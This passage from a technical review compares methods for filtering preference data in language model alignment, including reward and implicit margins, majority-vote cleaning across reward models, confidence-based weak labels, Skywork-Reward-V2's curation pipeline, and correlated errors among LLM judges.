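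The exact threshold may matter less than these comparisons suggest. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum difference in ratings from one to five points, which cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and peaked at a threshold of three. At higher thresholds, more of the chosen responses came from a stronger teacher model, so better responses may have made up for the smaller number of pairs. The experiment had no unfiltered run, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

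## Experiments that favour close pairs or combine two margins

Filters that keep clear pairs have often produced better models, but so has a filter that does nearly the opposite. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the lowest implicit margins, and their models beat those trained on random subsets. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) selected pairs with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one. Explicit and implicit margins measure different things, which explains part of the conflict. The rest concerns pairs with strongly negative implicit margins, and nobody has explained it well.

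### Keeping the lowest tenth

Qi and colleagues computed implicit margins with two public versions of Llama-3-8B, one from before preference training and one from after. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and used them to train a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, as a reward model. They used four datasets. SHP contains 385,000 human preferences, while Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000) have synthetic labels, which typically come from automatic scoring.

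The table gives each reward model's reported total score on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The plain average of the four category scores is in brackets.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.7056 (0.700) | 0.6882 (0.658) | 0.7008 (0.694) |
| Skywork | 0.7588 (0.779) | 0.7189 (0.730) | 0.7812 (0.796) |
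| UltraFeedback | 0.7327 (0.726) | 0.7018 (0.702) | 0.7391 (0.711) |
| RLHFlow | 0.7524 (0.759) | 0.7392 (0.739) | 0.7562 (0.756) |

By the reported totals, the selected subset beats the random one on all four datasets but beats the full data only on SHP. Qi and colleagues describe the total as the average of the categories, yet most totals don't match that average. By the plain average, the selected subset still beats the random one, and it beats the full data on three of the four datasets. Qi and colleagues also write that their subsets beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but the category scores show 10 wins out of 16, or 62.5%.

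Scores improved most on difficult chat, which tests subtle distinctions. The selected subsets beat random ones there by 12 points on SHP and 14 on Skywork, but by only 4 on UltraFeedback and 2 on RLHFlow. On reasoning, the full data did better than the selected subsets for every dataset, and even random subsets did better for three of the four. Gao and colleagues lost accuracy in mathematics by dropping difficult pairs, so a developer who drops pairs from either end of the ranking should check reasoning.

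On HH-RLHF, the human-labelled dataset on which Lin and colleagues had kept the largest explicit margins, the lowest tenth scored 0.7052, compared with 0.6798 for a random tenth and 0.7108 for the full data. Replacing the two Llama models used as selectors lowered the Skywork total only slightly, from 0.7588 to 0.7502 with a Tülu 3 pair and 0.7485 with a Gemma 2 pair, both still well above random selection.

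### Gains in the trained policies

Qi and colleagues also used the subsets to train a Llama-3.1-8B model with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 2.6% before this training.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
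| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The lead over random selection is 0.9 to 1.3 points, about the size of the standard error with 805 test questions. All four differences favour the rule, which is some evidence that it helps, but the comparisons are not independent because they use the same questions. Beating the full data is weak evidence that the rule picks good pairs, because a random tenth of Skywork also beat the full set, by 1.5 points. The time saving is more certain. On Skywork, scoring, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on everything.

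The comparison with one rival method in these experiments is not a head-to-head test against a filter for clear pairs, though it looks like one. Qi and colleagues attribute the method to Gao and colleagues and describe it as favouring large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty. But the filter Gao and colleagues proposed ranks pairs by the loss of DPO models trained on other pairs.

### Are the selected pairs close?

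The rule selects the tenth of pairs with the lowest signed margins, and a margin is negative when the selector scores the rejected response above the preferred one. If at least 10% of pairs have negative margins, the selected tenth contains only such pairs. This was probably the case on the two human-labelled datasets, since OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another only about 72% of the time.

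The length of the selected responses supports the same conclusion. An implicit margin is a sum over tokens, so near-zero margins should be more common among short responses and extreme ones among long responses. On Skywork, chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens in the selected pairs and 2,057 in the whole dataset. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length before ranking lowered the total to 0.7416. Length alone doesn't explain the gain over random selection, since taking the longest tenth of pairs achieved only a little over a quarter of it, with a total of 0.7302.

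There may also be a limit to how far down the ranking a developer can safely go. On SHP, keeping 15% of pairs gave 0.7106 and keeping 10% gave 0.7056, but keeping 5% gave only 0.6283. Too little data is probably not the cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a random 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for 0.7018. Wrong labels concentrated at the very bottom of the ranking would produce this drop, but that explanation is a guess without a random 5% subset for comparison.

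### Clear to the reward model, not yet learned by the policy

Huang and colleagues start from a property of the penalised objective. If a policy has reached the optimum, its implicit margin on every pair equals the reward model's explicit margin. The difference between the two therefore shows how much the policy still has to learn from a pair. Their score, the alignment potential, takes the absolute value of each margin first:

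$$M_{AP}=|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)|-|\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\hat r$ the policy's implicit reward, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair scores highly if the two responses have very different reward model scores but almost the same implicit reward.

The absolute values matter when the two scorers disagree. In one pair, the model must say what Zulu soldiers are called, or reply "No answer" if the accompanying text doesn't include the name. The text doesn't include it, so "No answer" is correct, but the reward model scored a wrong response 6.2 higher. The policy favoured the correct response, with an implicit margin of $-5.5$. Signed subtraction gives $6.2-(-5.5)=11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would make this mislabelled pair a top priority. The alignment potential is $|6.2|-|-5.5|=0.7$, below the average of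 about 1.3.

The table compares the two scores on this pair and on four invented ones.

| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Signed difference | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −6.2 | 0 | −6.2 | 6.2 |

The third row also shows the safeguard's drawback. If the label had been right and the policy confidently wrong, this would have been the most useful pair in the table, but the alignment potential would still have ranked it low. The safeguard seems worthwhile on the data that Huang and colleagues used. They took the top 10% of pairs under each score and had GPT-4 judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on the pairs with high alignment potential.

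The protection doesn't cover the last row, where the pair gets a high score even though the reward model gives the response labelled as preferred a much lower reward than the other. This couldn't happen in the main experiments, because the same reward model supplied both the labels and the explicit margins. A developer with human labels should keep the sign of the explicit margin and take the absolute value only of the implicit one.

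Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO converges at least twice as fast if each update uses the pair with the largest gap between its true margin and its current implicit margin. With ten possible responses, random pairs reduce the expected squared error by 10% per update, and the largest-gap pairs by at least 20%. The proof assumes that the developer knows the true rewards and scores the pairs again after every update. It also uses the absolute difference between the signed margins, which would be 11.7 for the Zulu pair if its explicit margin were correct. The theorem therefore supports training on the kind of pair that selection by alignment potential excludes, so the evidence for the practical score has to come from experiments.

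### Tests of the combined score

DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues replaced them with the policy's average log-probability per token. Their implicit margin therefore measures which response is already more likely under the policy before preference training, not what that training has changed. They divided each margin by its standard deviation and tuned a weight for the implicit one, which ranged from 0.5 to 5 across their experiments.

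The first test used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses from the model in training and labels from a reward model. Huang and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the same per-token log-probabilities as its implicit reward. Compared with a random 40%, this selection raised the two models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points, and their win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by large explicit margins, or only by small absolute implicit margins, also improved on random selection, but by less.

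In a second test, each model first received 10,000 pairs based on UltraFeedback prompts, then 10,000 more from one of three sources. The table shows the resulting length-controlled win rates.

| Model and training method | More UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | Rewritten prompts, largest explicit margins | Rewritten prompts, highest alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.7% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
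| Llama, SimPO | 35.8% | 41.1% | 43.8% |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.6% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.4% | 66.8% | 66.9% |

The combined score beat the explicit margin by nearly 3 points on Llama but by less than 1 on Gemma. Its large advantage over unselected data appears only for Llama with SimPO. Some of that advantage may come from the rewritten prompts, since no run used a random selection of them. Unlike the explicit margin, the combined score also has a weight to tune.

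In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) instead combine the reward margin with the distance between the two responses, and report gains on the same two benchmarks.

### Large and small margins side by side

| Study | Pairs kept | Scorer | Had the scorer seen the labels? | Labels | Share kept | Compared with | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Largest absolute explicit margins | Reward model trained for the purpose | Yes, all of them | Human | 40–60% in the best PPO runs | Random and full data | Policy win rate |
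| Deng and colleagues | Highest combined explicit and implicit margins | Public reward model and small DPO model | The DPO model had seen 2,000 | Human and synthetic | About 2–10% | Random and full data | Policy win rate |
| Gao and colleagues | Highest implicit margins | Six DPO models | Only those of other pairs in the dataset | Synthetic | 50% | Full data | Policy win rate |
| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed implicit margins | Public model with preference training | Not stated | Human and synthetic | 10% | Random and full data | Reward-model accuracy and policy win rate |
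| Huang and colleagues | Large explicit and small absolute implicit margins | Reward model and untrained policy | The reward model had produced them | Synthetic | 40% | Random data | Policy win rate |

The type of margin explains much of the disagreement over whether to keep pairs with large or small margins. Explicit margins come from a reward model's scores, and implicit margins come from the policy's probabilities. Huang and colleagues held the data, model and training method fixed, and found that selecting for large explicit margins and selecting for small implicit margins each beat random selection. Both can work because a reward model can score one response well above the other while the policy assigns them equal probability. Deng and colleagues found the two margins only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback.

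This doesn't reconcile Qi and colleagues with Gao and colleagues or Deng and colleagues, who all used implicit margins from models with preference training. The scorer's training data could matter here. If the scorer was trained on the same dataset it scores, a low margin means that the label conflicts with the other labels, which often indicates a mistake. If it was trained on other data, a low margin may only mean that the labels reflect a preference the scorer never learned. Model size seems less important than training data, since Deng and colleagues found that models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave strongly correlated margins after training on the same pairs. Gao and colleagues, though, found that a 7-billion-parameter model learned slightly better from its own ranking than from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking.

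The source of the labels can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF appear on both sides. The baseline can't either, since most of these studies included random subsets of equal size. The outcome measured may explain some of the difference in the strength of the results. Qi and colleagues found their clearest gains in reward-model accuracy, and their gains in win rate are close to the noise.

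A model's earlier training may also affect whether choosing close pairs helps. One of Deng and colleagues' baselines kept 6,000 pairs whose two responses depended on the prompt to a similar degree. Training Meta's finished chat model on these pairs gave length-controlled win rates of 28.2% and 35.0% on two datasets, compared with 22.7% and 31.5% for random pairs, and came within 2 points of their own filter. For the lightly fine-tuned model, the close pairs were no better than random pairs on one dataset and 1.6 points better on the other. That model had no earlier preference training, but neither did the policy that Qi and colleagues trained, and their rule still helped it slightly.

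### The most negative pairs

Results conflict most sharply on UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues found that DPO training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave less than half the win rate of training on random pairs. Qi and colleagues trained with DPO on the lowest tenth of pairs by the same kind of margin and did about as well as with random pairs, or slightly better. The two studies used different versions of AlpacaEval, so their win rates aren't comparable, but that can't explain why low-margin pairs did much worse than random pairs in one study and no worse in the other.

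The share of pairs kept could explain part of it. The 2,000 pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback. If both scorers ranked the pairs alike, those 2,000 would make up about a third of the lowest tenth, and the other two thirds might outweigh their effect. The fall in accuracy on SHP between 10% and 5% is consistent with this explanation.

Dilution is a less convincing explanation on HH-RLHF, because the selector probably rejected every label in the lowest tenth. A reward model that learned only from wrong labels should do worse than chance on RewardBench, but the one trained on these pairs scored 0.7052. Most of the rejected labels must therefore have been right, at least by the benchmark's standards. The selector would then be inaccurate on these pairs, which would explain why its most negative pairs did no harm, but not why they did better than random ones. They may correct a bias towards long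 answers, but the Skywork lengths show no sign of this, since chosen responses were 12% shorter than rejected ones both in the selected pairs and in the whole dataset.

A developer could settle much of this with one dataset and two scorers, one trained on part of that dataset and the other on different data. For each scorer, the developer would train separate models on the pairs with the most negative margins, the pairs with margins nearest zero, and a random subset of the same size. Until someone runs this experiment, it is safer to favour close pairs by ranking on absolute implicit margin, as Huang and colleagues did, because this leaves out pairs with strongly negative margins.

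### Evidence from 2026

Neither study seems to have a published replication. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists selection by clear margins and selection by uncertainty as separate strategies.

The closest new evidence suggests that the best choice of pairs depends on the dataset. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs once the policy separates them by more than a set margin. On a dataset with small reward gaps, setting that margin too high sharply reduced performance and made the model repeat itself. On a dataset with large gaps, setting it too low weakened the result. The paper's explanation is that clear pairs can make up for weak or wrongly ordered labels elsewhere, whereas reliable labels let training concentrate on pairs that the policy hasn't yet separated. This explanation fits the studies above, though none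 of them measured how reliable its labels were.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, larger margins came from worse rejected responses. As the minimum rating difference rose from one point to five, the average rating of rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while that of chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. The threshold affected the length-controlled win rate less than other training choices did. With a minimum difference of two points, the win rate was 37.7% in this comparison and 43.9% in another run with different settings, a gap more than twice as large as the spread across all five thresholds.

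## Experiments that filter by agreement among several judges

A filter based on margins usually relies on one or two scorers. A developer can instead ask several judges whether a label is right and act on the vote. The judges may be people, reward models or general-purpose language models. A vote is more reliable than a single judge only if the judges make different mistakes.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

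*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares thirteen cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Each method identifies unreliable pairs, then removes them or flips their labels.

| Rule | A pair is unreliable if | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score | Remove or flip |
| Reward gap | Its margin, averaged over eight reward models trained on the same dataset, is among the lowest 10–40% | Remove or flip |
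| Unanimous vote | All six public reward models score the rejected response higher | Remove or flip |
| Majority vote | At least four of the six do | Remove or flip |
| Prompt tags | Its prompt is not among the 6,000 most complex, or in a second version the 6,000 most diverse | Remove |
| Instruction difficulty | The prompt helps a language model predict the chosen response either very much or not at all | Remove |
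| Difficulty gap | The same measure differs least between the chosen and rejected responses | Remove or flip |

Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses of each cleaned dataset, then on the pairs with DPO. They used HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), HelpSteer2 (8,677) and PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), a dataset built around harmful prompts. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average score for the main methods.

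| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Single judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Single judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
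| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the reward models rejected was the only method to beat no cleaning on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With five different base models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 combined. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out heavily disputed pairs, so it probably has fewer bad labels to remove.

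The method also needs little compute. Scoring all of HH-RLHF with the six reward models took less than six hours on four GPUs, while using GPT-4o as the judge cost about $350.

### Why removal usually beat flipping

Five of the rules have both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average score in 16 of them. Flipping did better with the unanimous vote on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, and with the reward gap and difficulty gap on UltraFeedback.

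To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and their responses were generic or made up. Flipping the label doesn't fix such a pair, and some of the rejected labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors.

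Prompt quality may account for much of the benefit of cleaning. Selecting the 6,000 most complex prompts in HH-RLHF without regard to their labels discarded over 96% of the dataset, yet raised the score from 6.001 to 6.720.

In this setup, a wrongly flipped label trains the model to copy the worse response as well as prefer it, because the first training step imitates the chosen responses.

Whether flipping helps depends on how many of the rejected labels are wrong. Suppose a random 20% of 100,000 labels are wrong. On close pairs, a label with error rate $f$ carries $(1-2f)^2$ times as much information as a clean label, so we can convert each dataset into an equivalent number of clean labels.

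| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 100,000 | 20% | 36,000 |
| Judges reject 25,000 labels, 60% of them wrong: remove | 75,000 | 6.7% | 56,000 |
| The same labels: flip | 100,000 | 15% | 49,000 |
| Judges reject 20,000 labels, 90% of them wrong: remove | 80,000 | 2.5% | 72,000 |
| The same labels: flip | 100,000 | 4% | 85,000 |

Removing the labels that the judges reject works better than flipping them when 60% of those labels are wrong, but flipping works better when 90% are wrong. This fits the result on HH-RLHF, where flipping beat removal under the unanimous vote but not under the majority vote. A label that all six reward models reject is more likely to be wrong than one that only four reject.

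The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to explain. Removing the unanimously rejected pairs cut the score to 3.273, about half the score without cleaning. The majority rule removes all of those pairs and more, yet it scored 8.478. Both flipped versions scored about 3.2. Two other reward models also rated the three low-scoring runs poorly, so the cause is not a quirk of the main reward model. Yeh and Li offer no explanation, and a training failure is possible. Until someone repeats these runs, the gap between 8.478 and 3.179 is weak evidence about how much better removal is than flipping.

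Yeh and Li also argue that a vote works better than a single judge because two equally bad responses tend to get mixed votes, which makes their removal more likely. Under their rule, however, a vote makes removal less likely if the judges choose at random. At least four of the six reward models would reject the label only 34% of the time, whereas a single judge would reject it half the time.

### How far to trust the scores

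Because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, Yeh and Li could measure only how cleaning affected trained models, not how many errors each method detected or how many correct labels it discarded.

A reward model also provided the final scores, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the six that voted. With two alternative scorers, removal by majority vote still came first in six of eight comparisons. But one of those scorers uses the same design as one of the six voting models, so it is not fully independent.

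For the second measure, GPT-4o compared each model trained on cleaned data with the model trained on uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts. That sample gives a standard error of about three percentage points. The measure also counts ties as successes, so a model that was only as good as the uncleaned baseline would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all thirteen methods scored at least 58%, even though ten of them lowered the average reward.

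Random variation between runs may also explain some of the results. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20% and 30% of PKU-SafeRLHF by reward gap, the average scores were 5.998, 6.482 and 5.884. The peak at 20% may be real, or scores may vary randomly by about half a point. The majority vote's gains of 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 2.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF are well above half a point, but its gain of 0.3 on HelpSteer2 is smaller.

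### A weak model's most confident labels

A reward model trained on many people's labels also combines their judgments, because correct labels on similar pairs outweigh a mistake on one pair. Its labels could therefore be better than the individual human labels it learned from. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) tested this on HH-RLHF with very small models.

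1. They trained a weak model on 30% of the human labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. The weak model scored both responses in each remaining pair and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen.
3. They ranked these pairs by the absolute difference between the two scores and kept the top 30%, 50% or 75%.
4. They trained a stronger model on the kept pairs with DPO.

The outcome measure was gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the pre-DPO model's response. The table averages the results for the harmlessness pairs, the helpfulness pairs and the two combined.

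| Training labels | OPT, 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's most confident 30% | 70.03% | 66.87% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.80% | 64.00% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.27% | 61.03% |
| All of the weak model's labels | 66.70% | 60.80% |
| Human labels | 65.67% | 60.43% |

Training on the weak model's labels instead of human labels added only 1.0 point for OPT and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs added a further 3.3 and 6.1 points, so most of the gain came from selecting pairs. None of these runs used human labels on the confident pairs, which would be needed to tell whether the weak model's labels contribute anything beyond the selection.

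The human baseline is also unstable. In the runs behind this table, human labels gave 64.4% for the OPT model and 61.8% for the Qwen model, but another comparison in the same paper reports 71.5% and 71.1% on the combined data. The most confident 30% gave 67.7% and 71.3%, which is almost 4 points below the higher baseline for OPT and about the same for Qwen. Each figure comes from a single training run.

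Gold reward accuracy can show that training moved a model towards responses that the reward model scores higher, but not that people would agree. It also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If each model was compared with its own starting point, the baselines also differ, since the human-label models were first trained to imitate the responses that people had chosen. Afzali and colleagues used GPT-4 to check a related weighting method and found a similar advantage, but the filter itself was evaluated only with the reward model.

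Confidence is also an imperfect sign that a pair is clear. In one example, a user wants to avoid paying taxes, and both replies tell the user where to download something. The weak model chose one with a confidence of 0.9999 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the human label favored the other. At the other end of the scale, one pair consists of two identical replies, "You're welcome," so dropping it loses nothing.

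The weak model was much less useful on new responses. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote responses during training and the weak model labelled them, gold reward accuracy on HH-RLHF was 56.3%. A dedicated reward model of about the same size as the weak model gave 85.3%. Afzali and colleagues attribute the weak model's failure to the new responses being unlike the ones they had trained it on.

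### Skywork-Reward-V2's two stages

The reward model that scored those HH-RLHF experiments was itself trained on data filtered by agreement. Skywork AI gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage combines human and automatic labels. It began with about 80,000 pairs and grew to roughly a million over eight rounds.

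1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it is and what a good response needs.
2. Human annotators label some of the pairs. They may use search engines, run code and consult language models, but they make the final judgement. These labels form the gold set, which serves for testing.
3. Language models label other pairs, which form the silver set. The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on it.
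4. The team tests this reward model on the gold set and retrieves unlabelled pairs similar to those it gets wrong or is unsure about. If it gives the correct label a probability $p$ of at most one half, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which means four pairs at $p=0.6$ and one at $p=0.9$.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answers repeatedly, and the system combines the answers first within each model and then across models.

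The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It uses two consistency filters.

1. The best reward model from the first stage scores each pair. If it gives the existing label a probability above 0.5, the pair needs no new label. If not, the language models judge the pair as in the first stage.
2. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, provides another check. A pair passes if its original label agrees with this gold reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any additional labelling.

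Both filters use only the direction of the preference, so a label with a predicted probability of 0.51 passes just as one with 0.99 does. They therefore keep many close pairs that a filter based on large margins would drop. But like other filters that drop contrary labels, they inflate the rewards.

### What human labels add to the vote

Liu and colleagues tested their method on an early collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

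They also ran the eight rounds of the first stage without human guidance, using only language models and the best reward model from each round. The table gives average benchmark scores after the last round.

| Training data | Without human guidance | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Filtered | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 74.5 | 83.0 |

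Filtering added 2.0 points without human guidance and 6.8 with it. Flipping added another 0.3 points without guidance and 4.0 with it. The flipping result seems to contradict PrefCleanBench, but human checks of the filters suggest an explanation. Liu and colleagues sampled pairs from the second stage and asked people whether they agreed with each decision.

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
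|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models combined | 86% | 92% |

Flips by the earlier models were right only about 60% of the time, and at that rate removal beats flipping in the arithmetic above. Flips by the final pair of models were right 92% of the time, which is high enough for flipping to be better. The 27-billion-parameter model belongs to the same series as one of PrefCleanBench's six voters. The 60% may not hold exactly for PrefCleanBench because the datasets differ, but it makes the two results compatible.

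Combining the two earlier models was no better than using the larger one alone. Most of the improvement came from training a judge on human-verified labels, and adding a second judge contributed only 2 to 4 points.

More careful human labeling also helped. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and a guideline for the pair, and to 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included outside tools. Fewer than 20 annotators did this work over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

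These results have two weaknesses. The people who checked the filters may have followed the same conventions as those who labelled the gold set, which would favour the gold reward model. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs also tend to have clear winners, so a loss of accuracy on close or contested pairs might not show up in benchmark scores.

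### Three annotators on real user traffic

Human votes can also serve directly as the filter. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta develops the language models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators independently judged which of two responses was more engaging, on pairs drawn from user traffic. The researchers built three training sets from the same annotations:

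- **Unanimous:** only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed.
- **All labels:** every annotation, including conflicting ones on the same pair.
- **One random label:** every pair once, with the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. The standard kind scores each response separately, and the other reads both responses together and picks one. The table shows accuracy on test pairs with one random label and on test pairs with three matching labels.

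| Training data | Separate scores, one random label | Separate scores, unanimous | Joint comparison, one random label | Joint comparison, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these data | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All labels | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| One random label | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

On the unanimous test pairs, training on one random label per pair gave accuracy within 0.4 points of training on unanimous data, for both kinds of model. A developer who pays for three annotations per pair could instead collect single labels on three times as many pairs. Unanimous data reached about the same accuracy with fewer training pairs, so it may suit a developer with plenty of annotations but little computing power.

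Using all the labels did not help much either. It gave the best result in one column, the joint comparison on random labels, but the worst result among the three trained models in every other column. The results are reported without sample sizes, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are good enough for training but too noisy for testing. The standard reward model trained on unanimous pairs gained 4.0 points on the unanimous test pairs and only 0.01 on the random labels. Noise should shrink such a gain but not remove it. Even if annotators chose at random, a quarter of pairs would be unanimous. If both test sets contain the same pairs, a gain of 4.0 points on the unanimous ones should therefore add at least 1.0 point overall, unless the model got worse on the pairs that divided annotators. Either that happened or sampling error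 may have hidden the gain. A developer who tests only on unanimous pairs would not notice a decline on the others.

Nie and colleagues measured only the accuracy of reward models and did not train a policy on each version. Accuracy can't show whether unanimous data had spread the rewards further apart. They add that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

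In the same project, disagreement between two judges was useful. One version of the chat model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. In a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning of overfitting.

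### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among judges is less reliable than it appears when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. Now suppose that on 40% of pairs, all three follow the same cue and give the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time, while their errors on the other pairs remain independent. A unanimous verdict is then right only 88% of the time, and the share of errors among unanimous pairs is about eight times as high.

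Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine language models from seven families. The main test used 1,000 items on which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority answer counted as correct. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that $n$ judges are worth is about

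$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most $1/0.391=2.6$. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. They would have been right on 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The whole panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best judge.

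Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to items that divide people, but differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. The result also held for preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Methods that weight better judges more heavily closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

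Adding more versions of the same judge helps least. On product data from online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models that share a developer or base architecture. Changing the type of judge may not make errors independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

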